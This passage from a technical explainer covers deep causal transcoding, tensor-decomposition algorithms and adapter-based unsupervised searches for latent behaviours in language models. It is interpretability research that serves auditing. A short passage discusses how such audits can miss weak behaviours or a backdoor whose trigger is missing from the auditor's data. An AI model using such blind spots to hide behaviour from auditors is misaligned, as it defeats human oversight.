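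They fixed this by making the estimates perpendicular at the start of each round. The least-squares update comes afterwards, so the resulting directions need not be perpendicular. Suppose one estimate in the example already equals $v_1=(1,0)$. The extra step changes the other estimate to $(0,1)$, which has no overlap with $v_1$. The next update therefore contains only the contribution of $v_2$ and gives exactly $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Mack adapted this algorithm to the Hessian, using a single set of input directions because the Hessian is symmetric in its two input indices.

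### Importance minus similarity

Expanding the squared error shows what the decomposition rewards. In the same way that $(a-b)^2=a^2-2ab+b^2$,

$$\Big\|T-\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,u_\ell\otimes v_\ell\otimes v_\ell\Big\|^2=\|T\|^2-2\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,T(u_\ell,v_\ell,v_\ell)+\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle^2$$

where $T(u,v,v)=\sum_{i,j,l}T_{ijl}\,u_iv_jv_l$. The last sum has this form because the dot product of two rank-one arrays is the product of the dot products of their parts. The term $\|T\|^2$ belongs to the model and does not depend on the fit. Dropping it and dividing by −2 turns the minimisation into

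$$\max\;\underbrace{\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,T(u_\ell,v_\ell,v_\ell)}_{\text{causal importance}}\;-\;\frac12\underbrace{\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle^2}_{\text{similarity penalty}}$$

For the Hessian, $T(u,v,v)$ measures how sharply the response curves along $u$ as a push along $v$ grows. The penalty is large when two strong factors have similar inputs and similar outputs. Two factors with the same input direction but perpendicular outputs add nothing to the penalty.

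In the example, each pair gets the following score when its strengths are at their best values:

| Pair | Causal importance | Half the similarity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.432 | 1.216 | 1.216 |
| From the SVD | 2.048 | 1.024 | 1.024 |

The gap of 0.192 is half the error of 0.384, as expected from the algebra. But ranking single directions by importance would give the wrong answer. At unit strength, the blend $(0.894,\,0.447)$ has an importance of 1.431, while $v_1$ and $v_2$ have only 1.216 each, because a push along the blend activates both factors at once. The true pair gives the best result only when the two directions are fitted together.

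### All orders at once

The exponential network extends this to the whole Taylor series. Every derivative of $e^x-1$ at zero is 1, so the same $\alpha_\ell$, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ appear at each order. Expanding the $k$-th term of the loss gives an importance of $\alpha_\ell R^k\,T^{(k)}(u_\ell,v_\ell,\dots,v_\ell)$ and a penalty containing $\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle^k$. The loss weights each term by $1/k!$, and with those weights both series have familiar sums:

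$$\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{R^k}{k!}\,T^{(k)}(u,v,\dots,v)=\langle u,\Delta_R(v)\rangle,\qquad \sum_{k\ge1}\frac{\langle v,v'\rangle^k}{k!}=e^{\langle v,v'\rangle}-1$$

The first is the Taylor expansion of the response map read backwards, and the second is the series for the exponential. The problem becomes

$$\max\;\underbrace{\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,\langle u_\ell,\Delta_R(v_\ell)\rangle}_{\text{causal importance}}\;-\;\frac12\underbrace{\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\big(e^{\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle}-1\big)}_{\text{similarity penalty}}$$

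Causal importance now measures how far adding $v_\ell$ at scale $R$ to the source layer moves the target layer along $u_\ell$. The formula no longer contains any of the higher derivatives, so there is no need to compute them.

Equation 10 in *Deep causal transcoding* omits the strength $\alpha_\ell$ from the importance term and the diagonal ($\ell=\ell'$) from the penalty, but the derivation requires both. If $\alpha_\ell$ appeared only in the penalty, setting every strength to zero would remove the penalty without reducing the importance term. If the diagonal were missing, a lone factor's score could grow indefinitely as its strength increased. The post's last step, which computes the strengths, does include the diagonal.

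With the diagonal included, a factor whose importance at unit strength is $b$ scores $\alpha b-\tfrac12\alpha^2(e-1)$ at strength $\alpha$. The best strength is $b/(e-1)$, which gives a score of $b^2/\big(2(e-1)\big)$. Two identical copies of the factor would have to share that strength and would together reach only the same score, so a second factor improves the fit only if it captures something the first does not.

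The exponential version also distinguishes $v$ from $-v$. The linear and quadratic versions can't, because flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves $uv^{\mathsf T}$ unchanged, and flipping the sign of $v$ alone leaves $u\otimes v\otimes v$ unchanged. Researchers using those versions have to try each vector in both directions.

A commenter under the post questioned the whole approach because derivatives describe only local behaviour. This is true of the linear and quadratic versions, which use only the slope or curvature at $\theta=0$. The exponential version starts from the same derivatives but ends with a measurement at distance $R$, so it also depends on the model's behaviour there. The derivatives and the measurement agree exactly only if $R$ lies within the range where the Taylor series converges. Beyond that range, the formula is a reasonable quantity to maximise, but it no longer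 follows from the decomposition.

There is also no particular reason for a circuit's gate to be exponential. A gate of another shape would give its factor a different weight at each order, while the exponential network has one strength per factor across all orders. The fit therefore has to compromise between orders, to a degree that depends on $R$. When $R$ is small, the Jacobian dominates and the ambiguity of the linear case returns. When $R$ is large, high-order terms dominate, and they are probably noisy. Mack uses a calibration procedure to look for a value in between.

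### Orthogonalized gradient iteration

Mack's algorithm for the exponential version is orthogonalized gradient iteration, or OGI. It takes the loop of the modified ALS algorithm and substitutes the new importance term:

1. Choose starting directions. Project the target layer onto 32 random directions and compute the Jacobian of this smaller map, which takes 32 backward passes. Its right singular vectors are the starting $v_\ell$, and $Jv_\ell$, rescaled to length 1, is the starting $u_\ell$. The projected matrix has a rank of at most 32, so in a run with more factors the remaining starting directions are arbitrary.
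2. Make the input directions perpendicular. Keep $v_1$, remove from $v_2$ its component along $v_1$, remove from $v_3$ its components along both, and so on. (This is a QR decomposition.)
3. For each factor, compute the gradient of $\langle u_\ell,\Delta_R(v_\ell)\rangle$ with respect to $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$. The gradient for $u_\ell$ is simply $\Delta_R(v_\ell)$, which comes from running the model forwards. The gradient for $v_\ell$ comes from one backward pass.
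4. Replace $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ with their gradients.
5. Rescale every direction to length 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times, or until the directions hardly change.
7. Compute the strengths by solving the linear system $K\alpha=b$, where $K_{\ell\ell'}=\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\big(e^{\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle}-1\big)$ and $b_\ell=\langle u_\ell,\Delta_R(v_\ell)\rangle$.

Step 4 replaces the direction with its gradient and rescales it, whereas ordinary gradient ascent moves the direction only slightly towards its gradient. When a direction of fixed length is at a maximum, its gradient points the same way as the direction itself, so this replacement changes nothing. Maxima are therefore among the fixed points of the procedure, but this argument doesn't guarantee that the iteration converges to one.

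Step 2 of the loop replaces the similarity penalty with a heuristic: it pushes the estimates apart before each update. This limits how many factors OGI can learn in one run. With a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the limit is 4,096, because at most that many vectors can all be perpendicular to each other. The exponential network itself could have more factors.

Mack does not make the output directions perpendicular. When he tried it, training was less stable and the results were less interesting. He suspects that many input directions lead to a smaller number of output directions. When asked about this in the comments, he said the evidence was mixed, because in one trained DCT the output directions were on average less similar to each other than the input directions.

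OGI requires a modest amount of compute. Ten iterations with 512 factors take 5,120 backward passes. Computing a full Jacobian of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat takes 4,096, one for each output coordinate of its residual stream. OGI also needs a QR decomposition at every iteration, but this takes little compute by comparison. Mack reports learning 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU, using a single prompt and a model with 7 billion parameters. The quadratic version needs more compute per update because it has to differentiate through a derivative. The April 2024 search needed between 100 and 1,000 optimiser steps and learned its vectors one after another.

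### The earlier search as power iteration

The April objective turns out to be nearly a special case. Take an exponential DCT with a single factor and hold $v$ fixed. The best output direction is the one in which the target layer actually moves, so $\langle u,\Delta_R(v)\rangle$ becomes the length $\|\Delta_R(v)\|$. With the best strength, the score is

$$\frac{\|\Delta_R(v)\|^2}{2(e-1)}$$

Maximising this over $v$ finds the vector of length $R$ with the largest downstream effect. This is the objective in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* with $p=2$, except for the averaging over tokens and prompts.

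The earlier search's method of collecting vectors also resembles tensor power iteration, a known algorithm. For a tensor with equal input and output directions, power iteration replaces a vector $x$ with $T(\cdot,x,x)$, rescales it and repeats. If the factors are perpendicular, each step multiplies the overlap with factor $\ell$ by itself and by the strength $\lambda_\ell$, so the factor with the largest product of strength and overlap increasingly dominates. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that almost every starting point leads to one of the true directions, whereas repeated multiplication by a matrix nearly always ends at the single strongest direction. The tensor result gives some support to the hope behind the random restarts, that different peaks correspond to different features.

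Each start ends at the factor with the largest product of strength and starting overlap. A start that overlaps 0.3 with a factor of strength 2 and 0.5 with a factor of strength 1 ends at the stronger one, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Sharan and Valiant found that, with $k$ factors, the number of random starts needed to find a factor $c$ times weaker than the strongest half grows roughly as $k$ to a power proportional to $c^2$. If behaviours differ much in strength, an auditor who relies on restarts will find the strong ones repeatedly and could easily miss a weak one.

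One remedy is to subtract each factor from the tensor after finding it, so that the next run cannot return to it. The April search instead required each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. This also prevents repeats, but it rules out true directions that are not perpendicular to each other. After finding $(1,0)$ in two dimensions, the search can only choose $(0,1)$ or its negative, so it misses the true second direction, $(0.6,\,0.8)$. OGI avoids this particular error because it uses perpendicular vectors only as starting points for an update.

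### Which parts have proofs

The three versions of the DCT have very different theoretical support:

| Version | Algorithm | What theory guarantees when there is no remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | SVD of the Jacobian | Recovery if the true directions are perpendicular and their strengths differ |
| Quadratic | Modified ALS with perpendicular restarts | Recovery by a closely related algorithm if the true directions overlap very little |
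| Exponential | OGI | No known guarantee |

The condition in the middle row is incoherence, which limits the largest dot product between any two true directions. Sharan and Valiant's theorem requires that this dot product, multiplied by the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, be small compared with $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the number of factors. For randomly drawn directions in $d$ dimensions, $k$ must therefore grow more slowly than $d^{0.25}$. At $d=4096$, $d^{0.25}$ is 8, while Mack's runs use 512 factors. The theorem also covers only tensors whose input and output directions are the same, and it assumes an algorithm that replaces unfinished estimates with new random ones at regular intervals. Mack's version with a single set of input directions has no proof of its own.

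The algorithm seems to do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In simulations with 30 random factors in 100 dimensions, Sharan and Valiant recovered all the factors in almost every setting, including some with very uneven strengths. They believe the restriction on $k$ comes from their proof technique. *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* (Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin, 2014) shows that power iteration from a suitable start can recover random components with bounded error even when there are more components than dimensions. For third-order tensors such as the Hessian, the best guarantee that Mack cites covers about $d^{1.5}$ random directions, or about 262,000 at $d=4096$, but the running time grows roughly as $d^6$.

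The two directions in the worked example are too similar for any of this to help. Their decomposition is unique, but power iteration doesn't find it. From every starting point in the plane, it ends at or very near the blend $(0.894,\,0.447)$. Making the estimates perpendicular doesn't help either, because the first estimate still goes to the blend. The second must then start from $(0.447,\,-0.894)$, and its input direction stays there. For two equally strong factors, the blend stops attracting the iteration only when their dot product is below 1/3. For correlated factors, Sharan and Valiant recommend a hybrid that makes the estimates perpendicular for the first few rounds and then continues with ordinary ALS, but OGI has no such second phase.

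A real transformer adds the remainder $\epsilon$, which acts as noise. Anandkumar and colleagues show that, for perpendicular factors, noise of size $\varepsilon$ shifts the estimate of a factor of strength $\lambda$ by at most $8\varepsilon/\lambda$. But the bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is below a constant times the weakest strength divided by the number of factors. With 512 factors, the noise must be very small, and nobody has proved that the deep part of a language model's computation is that small.

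For the exponential version, Mack gives a preliminary demonstration that OGI recovers known factors in synthetic data, and argues that using more orders of information should bring the result closer to the directions the model uses. This is plausible, but extra information doesn't always help on real data. Sharan and Valiant also built word vectors from Wikipedia, using a tensor of how often three words occur near each other. With a window of five words, ordinary ALS correctly answered 37% of a mixed set of analogy questions and their own algorithm 46%, but a plain SVD of the two-word counts reached 54%. They could not tell whether the tensor was too sparse, the scaling was wrong, or nearby words have little three-way structure.

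In Mack's experiments on language models, by contrast, the exact linear version generalised worst on a held-out test, behind even the 32-direction approximation that OGI uses as its starting point. He takes the approximation's advantage as further evidence that the model's own directions are not perpendicular. But the approximation's input directions are also perpendicular, since they are singular vectors of a smaller matrix, so some other property of the projection must explain at least part of the difference.

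## From a fixed vector to an adapter

Mack defined causal importance only for steering vectors, and later work has mostly been limited to them too. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), for example, uses a DCT as a baseline and repeats the formula with one input direction and one output direction per factor. An adapter needs a third direction, because the amount it adds at a token depends on the activations there.

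### What an adapter adds at each token

An adapter on an MLP's output matrix adds $R\,BA\,m_t$ to the residual stream at token $t$, where $m_t$ is the MLP's hidden layer at that token. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $m_t$ over all tokens. Since $BA$ is the same matrix everywhere, the addition splits exactly into two parts:

$$R\,BA\,m_t=\underbrace{R\,BA\,\bar m}_{\text{shared by all tokens}}+\underbrace{R\,BA\,(m_t-\bar m)}_{\text{varies with the token}}$$

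The shared part is a steering vector, because the adapter adds it to the residual stream at every token. (Gemma-2 models are an exception, since they normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream.) The other part averages to zero over the tokens, and it is the only difference between an adapter and a steering vector. An adapter of any rank has only one shared vector, which lies in the column space of $B$.

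For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter has a reading direction $a$ (the single row of $A$) and a writing direction $b$ (the single column of $B$), both of length 1. If $R=2$ and $a\cdot m_t$ is 3 at one token and 1 at another, the adapter adds 6 units along $b$ at the first token and 2 at the second. The shared part is the average, 4 units, and the varying part is +2 at the first token and −2 at the second. The mean squared size of the whole addition is $(36+4)/2=20$. The shared part contributes 16 of this, or 80%, and the varying part contributes the other 4.

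For a rank-1 adapter, the shared part's percentage depends only on how uneven the readings are. It is 100% if all readings are equal, and 1% if the reading is zero at 99 tokens out of 100. Penalising adapters that act at many tokens, as Mack and Turner suggest, would therefore favour the adapters least like steering vectors.

The search can tailor an adapter to one short prompt almost freely. If the vectors $m_t$ are linearly independent, then for any list of readings, some direction $a$ produces it up to an overall scale. An MLP hidden layer with 16,384 dimensions is large enough for the vectors from a few dozen tokens to be linearly independent. A rank-1 adapter could therefore copy a steering vector exactly on that prompt, or act at only one token.

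The split is exact only at the adapted matrix. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) writes the whole difference between the adapted and original residual streams as $BAx$, but in later layers, other adapters and the frozen layers add to that difference. In the paper's own measurements, with rank-4 adapters on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, the average size of the difference grew from 18 after layer 5 to 321 after layer 38. The difference also varied along every dimension of the residual stream, whereas a single rank-4 product can vary along only four directions.

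The adapter's placement matters for a similar reason. An adapter on the attention weights changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and the MLP's response to that change varies with the input. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that in the standard layer design, no change to the attention weights can add the same non-zero vector to the layer's output for every possible input. Adapters on the MLP output matrix avoid this complication.

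### Causal importance for adapters

A search of arXiv found no published version of causal importance for adapters. The extension below follows from Mack's formulas by ordinary calculus, but it is untested and may not find coherent behaviours in a language model.

Let $J_t$ be the matrix that turns a small change at token $t$ of the source layer into the resulting change in the average target-layer activation. A steering vector makes the same change at every token, so the $J_t$ add up to the Jacobian $J$ of the response map. A rank-1 adapter instead makes the change $R\,(a\cdot m_t)\,b$. To first order the effects of the separate tokens add, and the target layer moves along an output direction $u$ by

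$$R\sum_t \big(u^{\mathsf T}J_t\,b\big)\,(a\cdot m_t)=R\;\mathcal T(u,b,a),\qquad \mathcal T=\sum_t J_t\otimes m_t$$

The tensor $\mathcal T$ has one index for the output coordinate, one for the coordinate the adapter writes to, and one for the coordinate it reads from. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and the MLP hidden layer is four times as wide, $\mathcal T$ has about 275 billion entries. As with the Hessian, automatic differentiation can multiply $\mathcal T$ by chosen directions without storing it.

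A rank-one term $u\otimes b\otimes a$ of this tensor pairs an output direction with a writing direction and a reading direction. The last two make up the rank-1 adapter $ba^{\mathsf T}$, and $u$ is the effect it should have. Fitting a sum of such terms is a CP decomposition, as for the Hessian, and expanding the squared error gives the same kind of objective:

$$\max\;\underbrace{\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,\mathcal T(u_\ell,b_\ell,a_\ell)}_{\text{causal importance}}-\frac12\underbrace{\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\langle b_\ell,b_{\ell'}\rangle\langle a_\ell,a_{\ell'}\rangle}_{\text{similarity penalty}}$$

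The penalty is zero for two adapters that write the same direction but read perpendicular directions. Two adapters that add the same vector in response to different patterns therefore count as separate factors, a distinction that a search over vectors cannot represent.

If all $N$ tokens have the same $J_t$, each must be $J/N$, and the tensor becomes $J\otimes\bar m$. Every factor then has the same reading direction, $\bar m$ rescaled to length 1. What remains is to decompose $J$, which is the linear vector problem, ambiguity included. In general,

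$$\mathcal T=J\otimes\bar m+\sum_t\Big(J_t-\frac{J}{N}\Big)\otimes\big(m_t-\bar m\big)$$

The second term measures whether the tokens where the model is unusually sensitive also have unusual MLP activations. To first order, an adapter can improve on a vector only through this term. The sensitivities are unlikely to be equal, because in these models a token can influence only its own position and later ones. A change early in the prompt can therefore affect more positions than a change near the end.

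The earlier adapter, which adds 6 and 2, shows how much this matters. Suppose one unit along $b$ moves the target layer along $u$ by the amounts in the first two columns:

| Effect per unit at token 1 | Effect per unit at token 2 | Response to the adapter | Response to its shared part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The shared part is 80% of the addition in every row, but it produces 71% of the response in the second row and more than the full response in the third. So the percentage at the source layer does not determine how much of the behaviour a vector would reproduce.

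Differences between tokens could also help to separate directions that the Jacobian confuses. Take the two directions $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$ from the worked example on tensor decomposition, and suppose that the model responds along $v_1$ only at token 1 and along $v_2$ only at token 2. The Jacobian is still $v_1v_1^{\mathsf T}+v_2v_2^{\mathsf T}$, from which the SVD returns two blends. The adapter tensor is

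$$\mathcal T=v_1\otimes v_1\otimes m_1+v_2\otimes v_2\otimes m_2$$

and if $m_1$ and $m_2$ are not parallel, this is the only way to write it as two rank-one terms. Multiplying the last index by a direction perpendicular to $m_2$ leaves just a multiple of $v_1v_1^{\mathsf T}$, which reveals $v_1$. So an adapter search might recover overlapping directions from slopes alone, where a vector search needs curvature. It would fail if both pathways responded at the same tokens in the same proportions. One short prompt also supplies few reading directions, because they all lie in the span of that prompt's $m_t$.

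A similar calculation is already in use for compressing transformers. *Robust Basis Spline Decoupling for the Compression of Transformer Models* (2026) computes the Jacobian of a function at many sample points, stacks these matrices into a third-order tensor and takes its CP decomposition. The aim is to rewrite the function as one hidden layer of simple scalar functions, which is also the form of a DCT. If the model between the source and target layers had this form, with the same directions at every token, each $J_t$ would be a sum of the same terms $u_\ell v_\ell^{\mathsf T}$ with weights $g_{\ell t}$ that depend on the token. Substituting this gives

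$$\mathcal T=\sum_\ell u_\ell\otimes v_\ell\otimes\Big(\sum_t g_{\ell t}\,m_t\Big)$$

The reading direction is then a weighted sum of MLP activations, with the largest weights on the tokens where circuit $\ell$ responds most strongly. The corresponding adapter would write $v_\ell$ wherever the MLP's hidden layer resembles that sum.

The first-order tensor contains no information about what happens at larger scales, a problem Mack also identified in the linear DCT. His exponential version extends to adapters if we treat the matrix $ba^{\mathsf T}$ as a single long vector. Causal importance becomes $\langle u,\Delta_R(ba^{\mathsf T})\rangle$, measured by running the model with the adapter at scale $R$. In the similarity penalty, $e^{\langle v,v'\rangle}-1$ becomes $e^{\langle a,a'\rangle\langle b,b'\rangle}-1$. One backward pass gives the gradients for both $a$ and $b$.

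OGI's step of making the estimates perpendicular has no obvious equivalent for adapters, though. Removing one rank-1 matrix's component from another usually leaves a matrix of rank 2, which is no longer a single factor. One could make only the reading directions or only the writing directions perpendicular, but either choice might exclude good adapters.

The most closely related published method, *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026), works in the opposite direction, turning trained adapters into vectors. It gives each of several trained LoRAs a strength $s_k$, computes the derivative of each layer's activations with respect to $s_k$ at $s_k = 0$, and averages that derivative over a dataset. The average is the single vector that approximates the derivatives with the smallest mean squared error. At the adapted matrix it equals the shared part $BA\bar m$, and at later layers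 it also includes the effects of earlier adapters.

Kunda and colleagues bound the two errors this introduces. One comes from the curvature of the activations as the strengths grow, and the other from how much the first-order effect differs between inputs. They report that their vectors control behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods, both singly and in combination. This supports using first-order reasoning to convert an adapter that already works, but it doesn't show that one could find such an adapter without labels.

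### How much of a trained adapter is a vector

To measure the shared part of ordinary LoRAs, Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on every linear projection of 18 language models with up to about 27 billion parameters. The 26 benchmarks were 17 tasks with labelled answers, such as science questions and topic classification, and 9 behaviours. Four behaviours were traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three were transformations of the input, such as repeating its last word. The other two were maps, a letter cipher and a lookup table, with arbitrary rules that a model could learn only from the training data.

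Their split has the same form as the one above, but it averages over different things. If $z(x)$ is the input to an adapted matrix at the last token of prompt $x$, and $\mu$ is its average over held-out prompts, then

$$BA\,z(x)=BA\,\mu+BA\,\big(z(x)-\mu\big)$$

So "shared" here means common to different prompts at their last token, and not common to all the tokens of a prompt.

In the residual stream, the LoRA's effect on each prompt had an average cosine similarity with the shared direction of 0.91 on the tasks and 0.84 on the behaviours. The shared component accounted for 83% of the effect's mean squared size on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours. At the adapted matrices, it accounted for 89% on both.

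These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that training had produced something close to a vector, because LoRAs with random weights also had cosine similarities of 0.84 on the tasks and 0.66 on the behaviours with their own shared directions. This is probably because the activations entering the matrices already have a large common average, which any fixed matrix passes on. Training did affect the shared direction. In trained LoRAs, its cosine similarity with a vector trained separately for the same benchmark was 0.64 on the tasks and 0.53 on the behaviours, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 in random LoRAs.

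The interventions are more informative. Gröger and colleagues first replaced each adapter's output with its shared vector at every position, then in a separate run subtracted that vector and kept the rest. They report how much of the LoRA's improvement over the base model survived:

| Benchmarks | Gain kept with the shared component alone | Gain kept with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
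| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

The shared component alone kept 86% of the gain across all nine behaviours, and most of the gain in every group. It was not necessary on the tasks, because the varying component alone also kept most of the gain, and two gentler ways of removing the shared component kept 84% and 75%. The LoRAs depended on the shared component much more on the traits. When the researchers scored the French trait with a language identifier, the shared component alone kept 99% of the gain and the remainder kept only 16% (medians over the training runs).

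The results depend heavily on the choice of average. When Gröger and colleagues averaged over every prompt position instead of using only the last one, the shared component alone kept 70% of the gain on the tasks and 55% on the traits. Removing it left 93% of the task gain. This average is closer to the split over tokens at the start of this section, so the 85% figure does not apply to that split. An earlier paper, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2025), gives more direct evidence about tokens. As Gröger and colleagues summarise it, LoRAs on a single layer added vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction across tokens, and steering vectors could induce the same behaviour.

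The low rank did not cause this uniformity. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without the rank limit, the shared component held 95% of the mean squared size of what the update added. But this larger share again did not preserve more of the behaviour. By itself, the shared component kept only 69% of the gain on the traits, against 87% for the LoRAs in the same comparison.

They also trained one constant vector per layer directly, without an adapter. Over the 17 tasks, mean accuracy was 0.746 with these vectors, 0.745 with the rank-8 LoRAs and 0.620 for the base models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 trainable parameters in total and the LoRA had 9.2 million. Mack and Turner's method has fewer than either, because it searches for a single vector at a single layer.

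All of this concerns supervised adapters. For the traits, the base model wrote the training answers under a system prompt describing the trait. For the transformations and maps, the correct answers followed from the rule, and the tasks came with labels. Training raised the probability of those answers. A trait's answers had the same manner on every prompt, so a constant push suits them well. An unsupervised search has no such examples, and the adapters it finds may rely more on the varying part.

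Researchers could check this by repeating the interventions on unsupervised adapters. Measuring the size of the shared part would not be enough, because it is large even for random weights. They could instead take the adapter that made Qwen-1.8B answer in Portuguese, replace its output with the average, and see whether the model still answers in Portuguese. The results for French suggest that it might, but nobody seems to have tried this.

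### Whether a fixed direction has enough capacity

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one direction applied to every input has too little capacity when some inputs need a strong correction and others should stay unchanged. This is algebraically correct. An adapter can come close to correcting the first kind of input and leaving the second unchanged if its readings distinguish the two.

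The results from Gröger and colleagues narrow the argument but do not refute it. Adding the same vector can affect inputs differently, because the frozen layers combine it with activations that depend on the input. To first order, the effect of a vector $v$ on a later layer is $J(x)\,v$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ differs between inputs. Constant additions kept 92% of the gain on their transformations as a group, one of which required the model to echo the input only if a condition held. A constant vector can apparently activate a conditional rule when the model can already evaluate the condition. But these benchmarks mostly measured whether a wanted behaviour appeared, and did not test whether a vector could avoid changing the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs.

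A vector's performance also depends on how it was obtained. Gröger and colleagues compared their trained vectors with three kinds extracted from activations, including CAA. On the nine behaviours, the trained vectors scored 0.68 on average and the best extracted ones 0.17. The failure of a CAA vector therefore doesn't show that a behaviour needs an adapter, because a better vector may exist.

An adapter seems to have a clearer advantage when the model doesn't yet have the ability. Gröger and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pretraining on 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens, LoRAs could make the model produce 40 to 42 of them, but constant vectors could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two were about equal. The results on the maps also suggest this advantage, since the maps' rules were new to the models and the shared component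 alone kept less of the gain on them than on any other group.

A latent behaviour is by definition one the model can already produce, so these results favour looking for vectors first. Some latent behaviours may still need different additions at different tokens, which was Mack and Turner's original reason for trying adapters.

Researchers can also restrict an adapter without making its output constant. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) contrasts adding an offset to a layer's input with changing how the layer transforms that input. Its adapters work in the space of each weight matrix's singular vectors. In the simplest case, they strengthen or weaken the matrix's existing pairs of reading and writing directions. The output of such an adapter still varies with the input, but the search covers far fewer directions. The method targets honesty, a named behaviour, so it isn't unsupervised in the sense used here,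 although the paper calls it self-supervised.

### The other meaning of causal importance

A neighbouring line of research uses the term "causal importance" for something else, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve rank-1 matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split up the weights that a model already has. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

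$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\mathsf T}$$

where there may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The causal importance of a piece is a number between 0 and 1 for each input. At 0, one can remove any amount of the piece without changing the model's output on that input. At 1, the piece has to stay entirely.

Checking every combination of removals is impossible, so a small network predicts each piece's score from how strongly the input activates it, $V_c\cdot x$. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its score and 1, so a piece with a score of 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength. One part of the loss penalizes differences between the output of the model with these weakened pieces and that of the original, and another pushes all scores towards zero. A piece should therefore keep a high score only if weakening it would change the model's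 output on that input.

| | Causal importance in a DCT | Causal importance in parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A direction that someone could add | A piece of the existing weights |
| The intervention | Adding it at scale $R$ | Removing some or all of it |
| Where the effect is measured | At the target layer, along a paired direction | In the model's output |
| What it applies to | An average over tokens and prompts | One input at a time |

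The 2025 experiments covered only toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They supplemented random removals with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible. The pieces they found were mostly interpretable, and they used them to edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions by hand.

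*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) brings this second meaning somewhat closer to adapters by showing that a transcoder, a network trained to imitate one part of a model, can be treated as a parameter decomposition. Each component's activation, $v_c\cdot x_t$, then also serves as its causal importance. The corresponding number in a rank-1 adapter is the reading $a\cdot m_t$, which determines how much the adapter adds at a token. The effect of that addition on later layers still depends on $J_t$.

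An auditor could get opposite answers from the two scores about a backdoor whose trigger is missing from her data. The parts of the weights that implement only the backdoor would score near zero on every input she has, because removing them changes nothing. But a push along the direction that normally signals the trigger could still change the target layer's activations a lot.

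## Searching for a different output distribution

*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a project posted on LessWrong, measures the change in the model's output, whereas *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* measures it in later activations. The project tested both adapters and the steering vectors extracted from them, and is one of the few to have trained unsupervised adapters on a language model.

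The author did 20 training runs. Each run trained 48 rank-2 adapters together, one on every transformer block (layer), and the post counts each set of 48 as a single LoRA. A run made one pass through 384 prompts with at most 128 generated tokens each, or about 49,000 in total. It used the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1.

The post calls the model Qwen1.5-14B-Instruct, but the author most likely used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Qwen's configuration file for Qwen1.5-14B lists 40 layers, too few for 48 adapters at one per block. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the Qwen Team, gives 48 layers for the 14-billion-parameter model, and the chat-tuned models in that series are labeled "Instruct".

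### Why divergence alone can produce gibberish

Let $P$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token and $Q$ the adapted model's. The post describes a loss with two terms. One rewards a large Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $P$ and $Q$, and the other is the negative log-likelihood of a token $y$ sampled from $Q$. With $\alpha$ as the weight of the first and $\beta$ as the weight of the second, training minimises

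$$\mathcal L=-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}-\beta\log Q(y),\qquad y\sim Q,\qquad \alpha=1.1,\ \beta=0.3$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, but it isn't symmetric. $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ gives most weight to tokens the original model favours, while $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ gives most weight to tokens the adapted model favours. The post's description in words fits either direction.

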